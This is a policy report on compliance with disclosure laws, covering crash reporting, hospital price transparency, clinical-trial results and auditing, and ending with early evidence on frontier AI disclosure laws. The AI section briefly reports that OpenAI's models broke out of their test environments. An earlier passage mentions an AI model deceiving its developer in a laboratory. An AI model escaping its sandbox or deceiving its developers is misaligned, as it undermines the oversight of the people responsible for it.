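In 2021 NHTSA ordered the companies it named to report crashes involving driver assistance that steers and controls speed while a person supervises (Level 2), or fully automated driving, which needs no supervision. A company must report a crash that meets certain criteria if the system was running at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

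The order has produced a large public database, but the number of reports depends heavily on how much data each company collects. In *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board looked at reports on driver assistance from July 2021 to December 2025. Tesla had filed 2,439, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had filed fewer than ten each.

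Tesla's systems may be involved in more crashes. But more than half of the 2023 models from nine other large carmakers could also steer and control their speed, so differences in the number of equipped cars are unlikely to explain a gap this large. Tesla's cars send data to the company after a crash, which is how it learned of 83% of the crashes it reported, while most of its competitors have to wait for someone to tell them.

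A company that waits to be told about crashes can learn of them late, as Ford did. In February and March 2024, two Ford cars running the company's hands-free system hit stationary vehicles, killing three people. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later, from an online forum that its staff monitored, and of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators called. Ford's cars sent data to the company, but the data did not include whether an airbag had deployed. Ford reported both crashes once it knew of them, so it seems to have obeyed the order.

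Consumer Reports (2026), a product-testing organization that campaigns for stricter safety rules, argues that the order is flawed because a company can avoid the duty to report by not collecting crash data. The duty starts when the company has "notice" of a crash. Consumer Reports wants any company that is technically able to monitor its cars to be required to find and report their crashes.

NHTSA replied in *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) that notice includes information from any source and in any form, including media reports and unverified allegations. This broad definition stops a company from ignoring a lawsuit or a newspaper article, but it doesn't meet the objection, because a company still has no duty to look for crashes. The NTSB's recommendation would address this more directly by requiring new cars with driver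 assistance to notify their maker automatically of crashes that the order covers.

There is no evidence that Ford designed its data collection to avoid learning about crashes, but the incentive to do so exists, and it gets stronger as the penalty for failing to report a known crash rises.

**Cruise.** A company can also report on time but leave out the worst part. On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise filed reports one day and ten days after the crash, and neither mentioned the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter. Cruise added this information the following month. It met the "published" level of compliance but not the "complete" one, and someone counting reports would have scored it as compliant.

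NHTSA's settlement with Cruise in September 2024 included a $1.5 million penalty. By then, Cruise had reviewed its other reports and amended four to add details about what its cars had done. Fortune (2024) reported that California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already taken away Cruise's license to run driverless cars, and that Cruise had suspended driverless operations nationwide and recalled all 950 of its cars. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency, but Cruise disputed this. Not all of the damage to Cruise can be attributed to the incomplete reports, because the crash itself was serious enough to cause much of it.

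In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had filed many crash reports several months or more after the crashes. Tesla told the agency that a fault in its data collection had caused the delay and that it had fixed the problem. If that is right, even the company that files the most reports was missing its deadlines, and the counts for any recent month were too low until the late reports arrived.

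### How thresholds and definitions shrink the record

NHTSA's amendments to the order took effect on 16 June 2025, so comparing reports from before and after that date can mislead. Consumer Reports pointed out that companies no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash in which a car needed towing but nobody died or went to hospital, no airbag deployed, and no pedestrian or cyclist was hit. For fully automated cars, a company can leave out a minor collision if it expects the damage to be $1,000 or less, unless its car was the only one involved or hit something. This excludes many cases in which another driver bumped into a stationary robotaxi.

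NHTSA set the damage threshold because, in its experience with thousands of reports, minor collisions rarely lead to useful investigations. This is plausible, but the company itself estimates the damage, so it can avoid reporting a crash near the threshold by choosing a low estimate.

Two other changes drew less attention but matter more for measuring compliance. Under the old order, a company had to file a report each month even if it had no crashes. Failing to file was a violation, so a company hiding a crash had to send the government a false statement. Since June 2025, companies without crashes no longer have to file, so a company hiding one can send nothing.

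The old order also required every company involved in a crash to report it, such as the carmaker and the service operator. NHTSA dropped this requirement as duplicative, except where companies have different information. Duplicate reports make crashes harder to count, but the two-list method needs them. When both companies had to report, someone could have noticed if the operator reported a crash and the carmaker did not.

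The agency still compares the reports with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints. Outsiders will find this harder because companies may ask to withhold the written description of a crash as confidential business information. A reader of the public database can't tell whether a withheld description contains an omission like Cruise's, which was in its account of what the car did.

The number of reports is rising despite the narrower rules. The NTSB's figures imply about 2,900 driver-assistance reports in four and a half years, or around 640 a year. NHTSA now expects 3,704 a year and says this is consistent with what it has received since the change. Neither agency explains the difference. More cars have these systems than in 2021, and late reports may have added to the recent count, so the increase does not mean that danger rose sixfold.

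The order may be less secure than it looks. It was due to expire in April 2026, and NHTSA planned to propose a permanent rule in November 2025, according to Mondaq. In May 2026 the agency was still planning the rule and was asking for a three-year "reinstatement" of its authority to collect the reports. The previous approval dated from March 2023. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval, so a company that failed to report during a gap in approval could argue that it had no duty to.

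### Who exposed the missing reports

| Record | Reported | Total | Compliance rate | Source of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work injuries needing a hospital bed, Michigan, 2016 to 2018 | 1,260 | 2,887 known; about 4,600 estimated | 44% or 27% | Hospitals and employers |
| Injuries that cost working time, employers' survey, six states | about 550,000 | about 890,000 estimated | 62% | Survey and workers' compensation records |
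| Yearly injury summaries to OSHA, for 2018 | 212,000 workplaces | 459,000 workplaces | 46% | Census data |
| Honda death and injury claims, 2003 to 2014 | 1,114 | 2,843 | 39% | Honda's own files |

Almost every missing report came to light because someone outside the firm's control had evidence of the accident. An injured worker goes to a hospital or files an insurance claim. A crash victim hires a lawyer, whose letter creates a record that a campaign group can compare with the official one. Police attend fatal crashes, and federal investigators then call the manufacturer. Journalists and people on online forums find some of the rest.

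This second record exists mainly for events that hurt someone. Events that harm nobody, such as a near miss or a fault that an engineer catches in time, are usually recorded only inside the firm. The same is true when an AI model deceives its developer in a laboratory, which SB 53 covers. Outsiders can then learn of the event only from employees who are willing to talk. The rates in the table come from events with victims, so they are probably too high for events without victims.

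People inside Honda knew about the omissions for about three years before the public did, which is a reason not to rely too much on employees to reveal them.

### Do heavy penalties discourage candor?

Many safety specialists think that punishing firms harshly makes them hide their mistakes. The inequality from the first section helps to show when this is right. Leave out the cost of writing the report, and assume that a firm caught hiding an accident suffers the same harm H as if it had reported it, plus the penalty F for staying silent. It reports when

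H < p × (H + F), or F > H × (1 − p) / p

If a firm has a 5% chance of being caught hiding an accident, the penalty for hiding it has to be more than 19 times the harm from reporting it. If reporting would cost the firm $1 million in fines and lawsuits, the penalty for hiding the accident must exceed $19 million. Raising the fine for the accident by $1 million would make hiding it more attractive unless the penalty for hiding it also rose by $19 million. If the chance of being caught is 50%, that penalty only has to match the harm from reporting.

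The specialists are therefore right about penalties for accidents, particularly where detection is unlikely. Their argument is much weaker against penalties for concealment, which encourage firms to report. A law can be lenient about accidents while punishing firms harshly for concealing them.

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an approach instruction. A United crew had made the same mistake six weeks earlier and survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, set up a scheme for reporting such near misses, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could take away their licenses.

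NASA took over the reports in 1976 and collects them through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It has no power to punish pilots, and it removes names before it shares anything. A pilot who reports an inadvertent violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

That is good evidence that protecting people who report leads to more reports, since the industry and the kind of mistake stayed the same while the recipient changed. It doesn't show the compliance rate, because nobody knows how many near misses occur. Pilots also have more reason to file when they think someone may have noticed their mistake, so the reports are a skewed sample of what goes wrong.

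The protection in aviation doesn't cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations, and airlines must still notify the NTSB of an accident immediately. It protects individuals, who could lose their licenses but rarely have a commercial reason to hide a defect, as a company might.

Under an FAA program, an airline that discloses a violation and corrects it promptly can avoid a fine. Southwest Airlines used the program in March 2007 to disclose that it had missed required checks for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying some of them before checking them, with the knowledge of an FAA supervisor. Two FAA inspectors took the matter to Congress. The FAA proposed a $10.2 million penalty in 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million in 2009.

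## Enforcement measures that raised compliance

Most of the compliance rates in the earlier sections have no comparison group. Britain's regulator wrote to employers that had not filed their pay-gap figures, and all of them then filed, but some would have filed late even without a letter. Researchers need similar organizations that a measure did not reach to learn what it achieved, and regulators rarely leave any out on purpose.

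Two measures have evidence from a randomized or natural experiment under a disclosure law. Researchers tested email reminders in a randomized experiment. Fines for hospitals that hide their prices rose under a formula that gave similar hospitals different increases, which created a natural experiment. Independent auditors and press releases have evidence of similar quality, but from pollution and workplace-safety rules. Those results carry over less directly, because a factory often has to buy equipment to obey such rules, while a company can usually obey a disclosure law by writing something down. The evidence on cure periods, complaint-driven enforcement and private lawsuits is weaker, because it comes from comparisons in which several things changed at once.

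### Reminders

*Impact of sending email reminders of the legal requirement for posting results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, published in the BMJ in 2014, covers 379 completed clinical trials of drugs already on the market. Maruani and colleagues picked 190 at random and emailed the people responsible a reminder of the legal duty to post results. After three months, 19% of the reminded group and 13% of the 189 that got no email had posted results, a gap that chance could explain. After six months, the shares were 24% and 14%.

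The reminder therefore added about 10 percentage points, with a margin of error from roughly 2 to 18. It produced results from about one in nine of the trials that would otherwise have had none. Emails cost almost nothing, so even a 2-point gain is a good return, but three quarters of the reminded trials still had no results after six months. The experiment doesn't show whether a second email would have worked as well. The reminders went to people who were already late, so they raised the share of results that ever appear but did not change the on-time rate.

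Researchers found a smaller effect in Germany. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* describes a 2023 study in which the German trial registry emailed investigators who had left a registration unfinished. Five weeks later, 11% of them had completed it, compared with 4% of those who got no email.

On 30 March 2026, the FDA tried reminders on a much larger scale, sending messages about more than 3,000 trials. If the 10-point effect held, they would produce about 300 extra sets of results within six months and cut the share of missing results from 29.6% to around 27%. An email from the regulator may work better than one from academics. But Citeline, a trade publisher, warns in *The FDA and trial results* that the mailing seems to have included trials with valid permission to delay and trials whose results the registry was still checking. Some of those results would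 have appeared anyway, so a simple count of new postings after March will overstate the messages' effect, and the FDA left no comparison group to measure it against.

### Notices that threaten a fine

The FDA can also send a "pre-notice" to warn a sponsor that it appears to have broken the law, and then a formal notice of noncompliance. As of April 2026, it had sent 232 pre-notices since 2013 and 8 formal notices since 2021, according to FDA Law Blog's *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't*.

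If the FDA sent a formal notice in every case that a pre-notice did not resolve, then 224 of the 232 recipients, or 97%, filed or showed that they had nothing to file. The agency has probably let some cases drop, so the true share is likely lower. It also chose which sponsors to write to, and may have picked those it expected to respond.

A 97% success rate does little when the FDA has averaged only about 18 pre-notices a year. With more than 3,000 trials apparently missing results, a sponsor's chance of getting one in a given year is around 0.6%. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the FDA responded to a petition from the campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines by agreeing to publish its pre-notices, but it refused to start imposing fines, citing its discretion. Sponsors can take that reply as a promise that F, the size of the penalty, will stay at zero.

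### Larger fines for hospitals

Since January 2021 every American hospital has had to publish its prices in two forms. One is a list of prices for at least 300 services that patients can plan for, such as a knee operation, though a hospital can offer an online price estimator instead. The other is a large data file of all its prices, including those negotiated with each insurer, which hospitals had treated as secret. KFF Health News' *A Progress Check on Hospital Price Transparency* reports that hospitals complied "begrudgingly" and only after losing a lawsuit against the rule. H, the harm they expected from disclosure, was therefore high.

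The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that runs the main public health insurance programs, enforces the rule. In 2021 the maximum fine was $300 a day for any hospital, or $109,500 a year. From January 2022 the maximum was $10 per bed per day, but never less than $300 or more than $5,500. This left the maximum unchanged for hospitals with 30 or fewer beds, raised it tenfold to $1,095,000 a year for a 300-bed hospital, and raised it to about $2 million a year for hospitals with 550 or more beds.

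For *Provision of Hospital Price Information After Increases in Financial Penalties*, Kong and Ji (2023) checked the websites of 4,377 hospitals in December 2021 and again in December 2022. The share posting at least one negotiated price rose from 70.4% to 87.7%. Of the 1,295 hospitals that had posted none at the first check, 866 had done so by the second, while 107 that had posted prices stopped.

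The formula let Kong and Ji separate the effect of the fine from the effect of hospital size. Large hospitals have bigger computer departments, so they might have improved faster for that reason alone. If so, improvement should have increased with size among all hospitals. It did so only between 31 and 550 beds, where the fine also increased with size, and was flat among the smallest and largest hospitals. In 2021, before the fines changed, size also had no clear relation to posting within that middle range.

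They estimate that each additional $500,000 of potential fine raised the posting rate by 2.9 percentage points. The average maximum fine rose by about $401,000, so

0.401 × 5.9 points per $1 million ≈ 2.4 points

which is about 13% of the 17.3-point rise. An alternative version that controls for the number of beds almost doubles the effect, to about a quarter of the rise, with a wider margin of error. Either way, most of the increase came from something else. Hospitals whose fine did not change at all still gained about 15 points.

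Those 15 points may include some effect of enforcement. In June 2022 CMS imposed its first fines, about $1.1 million in total on two hospitals in the same system. If that news raised compliance equally at every hospital, the study would miss the effect because it only compares hospitals whose fines rose by different amounts. The study is therefore good evidence on how the size of fines affects compliance, but it doesn't show whether having fines at all matters.

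Hospitals responded surprisingly strongly to the higher maximum fine, given how rarely CMS fined anyone. It fined only two of the 1,295 hospitals that disclosed nothing, or about 0.15%. At that rate, the average increase in the maximum fine raised the expected penalty by only about $620 a year, which is trivial for a hospital. Hospitals must have overestimated the chance of detection, cared about being named, or consulted lawyers who took the higher maximum seriously.

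Kong and Ji suggest that raising the potential fine by another $1.4 million per hospital would lift the compliance rate above 95%. This assumes that the effect of fines is linear, even for hospitals that have not complied so far. The 429 hospitals that disclosed nothing in either year were small, with 86 beds on average, and their potential fine already equaled 0.77% of revenue, compared with 0.49% for all hospitals.

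Researchers disagree about why the last hospitals held out. Kong and Ji doubt that lack of money explains it, because 82% of hospitals with 30 beds or fewer had posted prices by the end of 2022. But *Price Transparency Compliance Among Hospitals Caring for Disadvantaged Populations* (2026) found that hospitals with poorer patients complied less, and that the hospitals that did comply often charged higher facility fees. The second finding is evidence against the idea that noncompliant hospitals were mostly hiding high prices. The study recommends technical help instead of fines that would fall hardest on poor hospitals. If C, the cost of preparing the disclosure, is the obstacle, a bigger fine is an expensive way to raise compliance.

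### Why the hospital counts disagree

Four groups measured compliance with the hospital rule between September 2022 and March 2023, and their results ranged from 24.5% to about 93%.

| What a hospital had to have done | Who counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Posted a price file of any kind | Inspector General, January to March 2023 | about 93% |
| Posted at least one price negotiated with an insurer | Kong and Ji, December 2022 | 87.7% |
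| Passed the checks that an outsider can make without asking the hospital | CMS officials, September to November 2022 | 70% |
| Met every requirement that the auditors tested | Inspector General, January to March 2023 | 54% |
| Met every requirement, as campaigners read the rule | PatientRightsAdvocate.org, early 2023 | 24.5% |

The 70% comes from *Hospital Price Transparency*, by Seshamani and Jacobs (2023), two CMS officials who reported on 600 randomly chosen hospitals. An earlier CMS check of 235 hospitals had found 27%. The officials credit the increase to their education, monitoring and enforcement. But the earlier check was in the first two months of the rule, when many hospitals had not got round to posting prices. By Kong and Ji's looser test, 70% were already posting prices in December 2021, before the fines went up.

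The 54% compliance figure comes from *Not All Selected Hospitals Complied With the Hospital Price Transparency Rule* (2024), an audit of 100 hospitals by the Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services. The auditors found that 37 of the hospitals broke at least one requirement and estimated that 46% of all 5,879 covered hospitals did. The estimate is higher because the sample deliberately included many hospitals from the three largest systems, which did well. CMS objected that the sample's mix didn't match the national one, but the auditors weighted the results to the true number of hospitals in each group, which addresses most of that objection.

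Only five of the 100 hospitals had no file. The common failures were files more than a year out of date, missing negotiated prices and wrongly formatted file names. A wrongly formatted name breaks the law and can stop software from finding the file, but it is not the same as hiding prices.

PatientRightsAdvocate.org, which campaigns for price transparency, reads the rule most strictly, and its sample of 2,000 hospitals concentrates on the largest systems. In August 2022 the group reported low compliance at the three largest systems, so the Inspector General's auditors gave them extra attention. The auditors found that 28 of 30 hospitals met the rules for the data file. Some hospitals may have fixed their files in the intervening months, but much of the gap more likely comes from different readings of the rule. For example, a cell marked "n/a" can mean that the hospital doesn't offer a service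 or that it is withholding the price, and an outsider can't tell which. The American Hospital Association, which represents the hospitals, called the group's analysis flawed and pointed to the CMS figure instead.

Searches can also undercount posted files, because a researcher who finds nothing may have looked in the wrong place. CMS staff more than once followed up a complaint about a missing file and found the file online. Kong and Ji add that some hospitals have a reason to "quasi-comply" by posting prices where few people will find them, which lowers the risk of a fine while revealing little.

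### Hospital enforcement from 2023 to 2026

CMS's enforcement has varied widely from year to year. Its *Enforcement Actions* lists 28 fines: 2 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 3 in 2024, 10 in 2025 and 1 in early 2026. Nine of the first 27 went to hospitals with 30 beds or fewer, according to Missouri Rural Health Information Center's *Hospital Price Transparency Fine Enforcement in 2025* (2025).

The rule itself also changed in July 2024, when hospitals had to start using a standard file format. *Just 34.5% of reviewed hospitals fully compliant with federally-mandated price transparency rule* reports that PatientRightsAdvocate.org found 34.5% of the 2,000 hospitals it reviewed compliant in early 2024. Late that year it found 21%, and *Just 21% of U.S. hospitals complying with federal price transparency rule* counts 449 hospitals that had gone from compliant to noncompliant. Many had probably left an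 old file in place after the requirements changed, so a forecaster who saw only the two percentages might mistake the drop for defiance of the law.

In February 2025 President Trump ordered stronger enforcement of price transparency rules and the disclosure of actual prices instead of estimates. Later that year TechTarget's *Fewer hospitals posting prices despite price transparency push* reported that many hospitals had stopped posting prices in dollars. In January 2026 CMS began offering reduced fines to hospitals that give up their right to a hearing. In April it began enforcing new requirements, including a statement by a senior official that the price file is accurate and complete, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Rural Health's *Hospital Price Transparency*.

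Between April and early June 2026 CMS sent letters to 519 hospitals, and the health secretary announced that "the grace period has ended". Some letters were warnings and others demanded a plan for correction, according to WHYY's *Trump administration warns more than 500 hospitals to provide more price information* (2026), an Associated Press report. The consulting firm Forvis Mazars dates one fine to 2 June in *Price Transparency Enforcement* (2026), but it counts 28 fines in total, the same number as CMS's own list, where the latest is dated 4 February.

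*Majority of Hospitals Still Noncompliant with Hospital Price Transparency Rule* reports that 49% of the hospitals PatientRightsAdvocate.org reviewed were compliant by September 2026. The organization's count of fines was still 28, so the spring letters had apparently not yet led to any. It wants tougher enforcement, but it gives most of the credit for the improvement to CMS's technical specifications, published answers and webinars, which helped hospitals get the format right. No comparison group exists to test this explanation, and hospitals had also had two more years to get used to the format.

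The gain was mostly in formal compliance. Only 360 of the 2,000 hospitals (18%) gave dollar prices for at least half of their items, according to the television station WFTV. Many of the others gave percentages or formulas that patients can't turn into prices.

CMS has put little pressure on hospitals to post accurate data. GAO's *Health Care Transparency* (2024) reports that the agency checked whether files contained the required types of data but did not routinely check that the prices were right or that every service was listed. It had never fined a hospital for incomplete or inaccurate data. CMS officials told GAO they lacked the staff to check everything. GAO replied that CMS could check a random sample of hospitals, as it does in other programs, or compare hospitals' posted prices with those that insurers must publish. This comparison applies the two-list method to prices and needs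 no cooperation from the hospital.

### Auditors the firm doesn't choose

The best evidence on accuracy comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant normally picks and pays its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a new system. A lottery assigned each plant's auditor, a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, and separate technicians repeated some of the measurements without warning. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched the technicians'.

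Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully when the plant was not paying them, so the improvement came from the arrangement and not from hiring more honest people. Plants under the new system then cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

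The experiment can't show which measure mattered most, because random assignment, central payment, surprise checks and pay for accuracy all began at about the same time. A law that copied only one of them might have a much smaller effect. The experiment also depended on chimney readings, which a second team with the same instrument should be able to reproduce, whereas auditors may disagree in good faith about whether a company followed its own written policy.

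The Gujarat experiment is nonetheless the strongest evidence that any enforcement measure makes filed reports more truthful, and it is relevant to laws that require audits. Under New York City's hiring law, the employer chooses and pays the auditor, as Gujarat's plants did. Illinois also lets frontier developers pay their auditors but forbids tying the payment to the result. This removes the most direct incentive to report favorably, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to please the developer.

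### Press releases

In 2009 the workplace safety agency OSHA began sending press releases about serious violations to local media and trade publications when the fine was at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *'Regulation by Shaming'*. Firms fined just above and just below this cutoff are much alike apart from the publicity. In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) therefore used the cutoff to measure how the publicity affected other workplaces nearby in the same industry.

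After OSHA issued a press release about safety violations at one workplace, later inspections found 73% fewer violations at neighboring workplaces, and fewer of their workers were injured. Johnson calculates that OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to match the improvement from one press release. His evidence suggests that employers feared their workers might organize, complain or leave after reading about a dangerous competitor.

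The comparison with inspections slightly overstates the value of press releases, because OSHA can only publicize violations that its inspectors have found. The result therefore supports publicizing fines but not replacing inspections. The effect may also have shrunk since. According to a summary by the American Economic Association, unions have lost power and local newspapers have closed, though workers now publicize bad employers on social media.

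Whether publicity works for missing documents is less certain. A story about a late filing would not alarm workers the way a story about a worker crushed by a machine does. The nearest evidence from a disclosure law comes from the European version of the tracker that the Oxford group runs for American clinical trials. After its launch, campaigners and politicians used its figures to press universities and hospitals. *Improving research transparency with individualized report cards* reports that research institutions then improved rapidly. The effect of publishing the list alone is unknown, because the campaign accompanied the tracker and institutions that cared about their reputations may have responded first.

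### Cure periods

The argument for a cure period is that most violators correct the problem once they are told about it. The record of hospital price disclosure supports this. From 2021 to 2023 CMS opened enforcement actions against 1,287 hospitals and fined 14 of them, about 1%. Most of the others made the corrections CMS asked for, although some cases were still open when GAO counted. Fining them would have added expense and legal disputes and produced few additional price files.

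The argument against warnings is that a company can wait for one before it complies. A hospital that posted no prices in 2021 typically got 90 days to respond to a warning, and if it did not respond, CMS asked for a correction plan. The average case opened that year lasted 357 days. The hospital kept its prices secret during that time and paid no fine if it eventually complied.

CMS tightened its enforcement process in April 2023. According to the American Hospital Association's *CMS announces changes to hospital price transparency enforcement process* (2023), CMS would no longer first warn hospitals that had no file or price list, and it would automatically fine hospitals that missed their correction deadlines. Cases opened in 2023 took an average of 153 days to close. GAO's averages include only cases closed by May 2024, so they leave out the slowest 2023 cases and overstate the fall in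 closing time. CMS had also hired a contractor and installed a new computer system, which would have sped up cases even under the old deadlines.

The trial-reporting law's fine looks harsher, but the daily penalty starts only if a sponsor hasn't fixed the violation within 30 days of a formal notice from the FDA. The FDA had sent eight such notices by April 2026, so nearly all sponsors with missing results have never been subject to the daily fine.

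These cases suggest that the length of a cure period matters less than what triggers it. A period that starts on the day of the violation gives companies a short extension, but if it starts only when an official writes a letter, a company can put off complying until then, and the official may never write one.

### Complaints or proactive checks

CMS officials told GAO that following up complaints was the best way to find the hospitals most likely to be breaking the rule, and violation rates offer some support for this. From 2021 to 2023, when CMS chose hospitals to review largely from complaints, it found violations at 74% of the 1,746 it reviewed. The Inspector General estimated a rate of 46% from a random sample. The two used different checklists, and some of the CMS reviews took place earlier, when compliance was lower, but complaints probably still helped CMS find violators.

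These measures worked because many people complained. By September 2022, CMS had a list of about 1,800 hospitals with complaints against them, close to a third of all those covered. Anyone can see that a hospital's price file is missing, the agency had an online complaint form, and organized campaigners had a reason to use it. New York City's agency got almost no complaints about hiring software, which applicants can't see, and it missed most of the potential violations that the State Comptroller's staff later found.

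Complaints also reveal little about accuracy. A patient can report a missing price but has no way to know that a posted price is wrong. An authority has to check accuracy itself, and random checks also reach organizations that nobody has complained about. No experiment has compared complaint-driven enforcement with proactive checking under a disclosure law. The best evidence for proactive checking is still Britain's pursuit of late pay-gap filers.

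### Private lawsuits

Washington State's salary-range law, which has let job applicants sue since 2023, is the clearest example of what happens when lawyers look for missing disclosures. Applicants could at first claim $5,000 each, so one advert with 100 applicants could cost an employer $500,000, fifty times Colorado's maximum fine. Law firms filed scores of proposed class actions.

Compliance did rise faster in Washington, where the share of Indeed adverts showing pay rose 15 points between August 2023 and September 2024, compared with 7 points in Colorado. Washington had more room to improve, but it also closed more of its gap, gaining 15 of a possible 25 points while Colorado gained 7 of a possible 19. If the lawsuits caused the whole difference, they led employers to add pay to roughly an extra fifth of the adverts that still lacked it. However, Colorado's law was two years older, and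 the employers still not complying there may have been less willing to change.

Critics say private suits reward lawyers for finding even minor violations and give employers no chance to fix honest mistakes. In 2025 Washington's legislature partly agreed, cutting minimum damages to $100 and, until July 2027, giving employers five working days to correct an advert after a written complaint. A few months later the state's supreme court ruled that applicants could sue without proving that they genuinely wanted the job. A count of Washington adverts after these changes could show whether a correction period weakens private enforcement, but other trends in job advertising would make the result harder to interpret.

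Private lawsuits probably lead more employers to publish salary ranges but achieve little else. A screenshot is enough to prove that a job ad omits the salary, but proving that a range is dishonest requires the employer's payroll records, and few lawyers will pay for that litigation when easier cases are available.

### The measures compared

The measures tested on disclosure laws come first, in order of the strength of the evidence, followed by those tested only on other rules.

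| Measure | Evidence | Effect | Level of compliance it moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email reminders | Randomized experiment, 379 clinical trials | 24% posted results within six months, against 14% without a reminder | Published, but after the deadline |
| Larger maximum fines | Natural experiment, 4,377 hospitals | 2.9 points for each extra $500,000; 13% of the year's rise, perhaps up to a quarter | Published |
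| Warnings backed by a possible fine | Agency records, no comparison group | Only 14 of 1,287 hospital cases had led to a fine when GAO counted; 8 formal notices after 232 FDA pre-notices | Published, and some missing items |
| Private lawsuits | Comparison of two states | 15 points in Washington, 7 in Colorado | Published |
| Standard format and technical help | Campaigners' counts, with the rules changing between them | 21% of hospitals compliant in late 2024, 49% in September 2026 | Complete in form, though few gave usable prices |
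| Shorter cure period | Before and after, with other changes at the same time | Average case fell from 357 to 153 days, partly because slow cases are missing | Published and complete, sooner |
| Choosing whom to check by complaints | Comparison with a random sample | Violations at 74% of hospitals checked, against an estimated 46% of all hospitals | Not measured |
| Randomly assigned, centrally paid auditors | Randomized experiment on pollution reports, 473 plants | About 80% fewer false reports of compliance | Accurate |
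| Press releases about violations | Cutoff design, workplace safety | One press release matched 210 inspections | None; it improved safety, not disclosure |

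## What AI disclosure laws have produced so far

The frontier AI laws are too new for the kind of before-and-after studies that researchers have done on job adverts and hospital prices. By December 2026, SB 53 had applied for eleven months, and the European Commission's power to fine providers of general-purpose models had applied for four. Researchers have counted documents connected with the EU AI Act and an Australian policy that binds government agencies. The evidence on SB 53 comes mostly from a dispute over one model release and a lawsuit over one break-in, and many of the important facts in both are still claims by one side.

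### Safety frameworks under SB 53

The largest developers published safety frameworks before California's SB 53 required them. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first versions in 2023, Google DeepMind in 2024, and Meta and xAI in 2025. We therefore can't calculate a take-up rate for these five, meaning the share of developers without a published framework that released one after the law took effect. They would probably have had frameworks on their websites in 2026 without the law, so a high rate of published frameworks is weak evidence that SB 53 works. A frontier developer that had not published a framework before 2026 would be a better test.

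SB 53 may have had more effect on what the frameworks promise. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models approached certain danger thresholds, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. SB 53 makes frameworks binding, which gives developers a reason to delete a promise to pause, since it is among the most expensive they could have to keep.

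Competition also gives developers a reason to loosen their safety promises. In April 2025, five months before Governor Newsom signed the act, OpenAI wrote that it might relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable ones. At that time the act could not yet punish developers for breaking their promises, and nobody has separated the law's effect on these promises from that of competition.

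Completeness is harder to score, because California has not settled what a complete framework looks like. Ziosi and colleagues list the questions still facing the state in November 2026, and they include how detailed the frameworks should be and which companies the law should cover. Two careful reviewers could compare the same framework with the act's ten topics and disagree about a topic that gets one vague sentence. A forecast about complete frameworks has to name the person or office whose reading will decide it. (Some of the report's contributors have since taken jobs close to the subject, one at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI.)

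The result also depends on when the framework is checked. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules because its models had broken out of their test environments. Scores from March and December would therefore be for different versions of the framework.

### Training data and xAI's lawsuit

On 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013, California's law on training-data documentation, was due to take effect, Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general to block it. The company argues that its choices of training data are trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public" (Bloomberg Government, *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*, 2025). It also argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment (PPC Land, *xAI sues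 California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*).

In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. An appeal or a final judgment could still block the law, so anyone forecasting compliance in 2027 should check the court's docket first.

The lawsuit is evidence about H, the harm a company expects from disclosure. A company that cared only about AB 2013's penalty could have ignored the law, because the expected penalty is tiny. xAI sued instead, so it must have expected real harm from disclosing and at least some harm from openly defying the law. But the suit isn't a sign that xAI or any other company will refuse to publish. American hospitals also sued over their price disclosure rule and lost, and about 70% of them were posting negotiated prices by the end of the first year.

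The two arguments in the lawsuit also suggest how companies are likely to comply. AB 2013 calls for a high-level summary, so a company that regards its data as secret can describe it too generally for a competitor to learn anything. If xAI loses, the main question will be how specific the documents are.

### The EU AI Act on Hugging Face

Smaller developers are harder to follow because there are so many of them. Most share their work on Hugging Face, the largest website for distributing AI models and datasets. In *Studying AI Act Mentions*, Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026) searched every public repository created on the site up to 2 September 2026 for references to the EU AI Act. The cutoff was a month after the Commission gained the power to fine model providers. They searched the repositories' description pages (called cards), discussion threads and change logs.

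Two people read and labelled all 2,000 cards that matched a keyword search, and 1,394 of them mentioned the law. That is about one in 3,000 of the roughly 4.2 million cards. Most of the false matches came from the abbreviation "AIA", which is also the code for Arosi, a language of the Solomon Islands.

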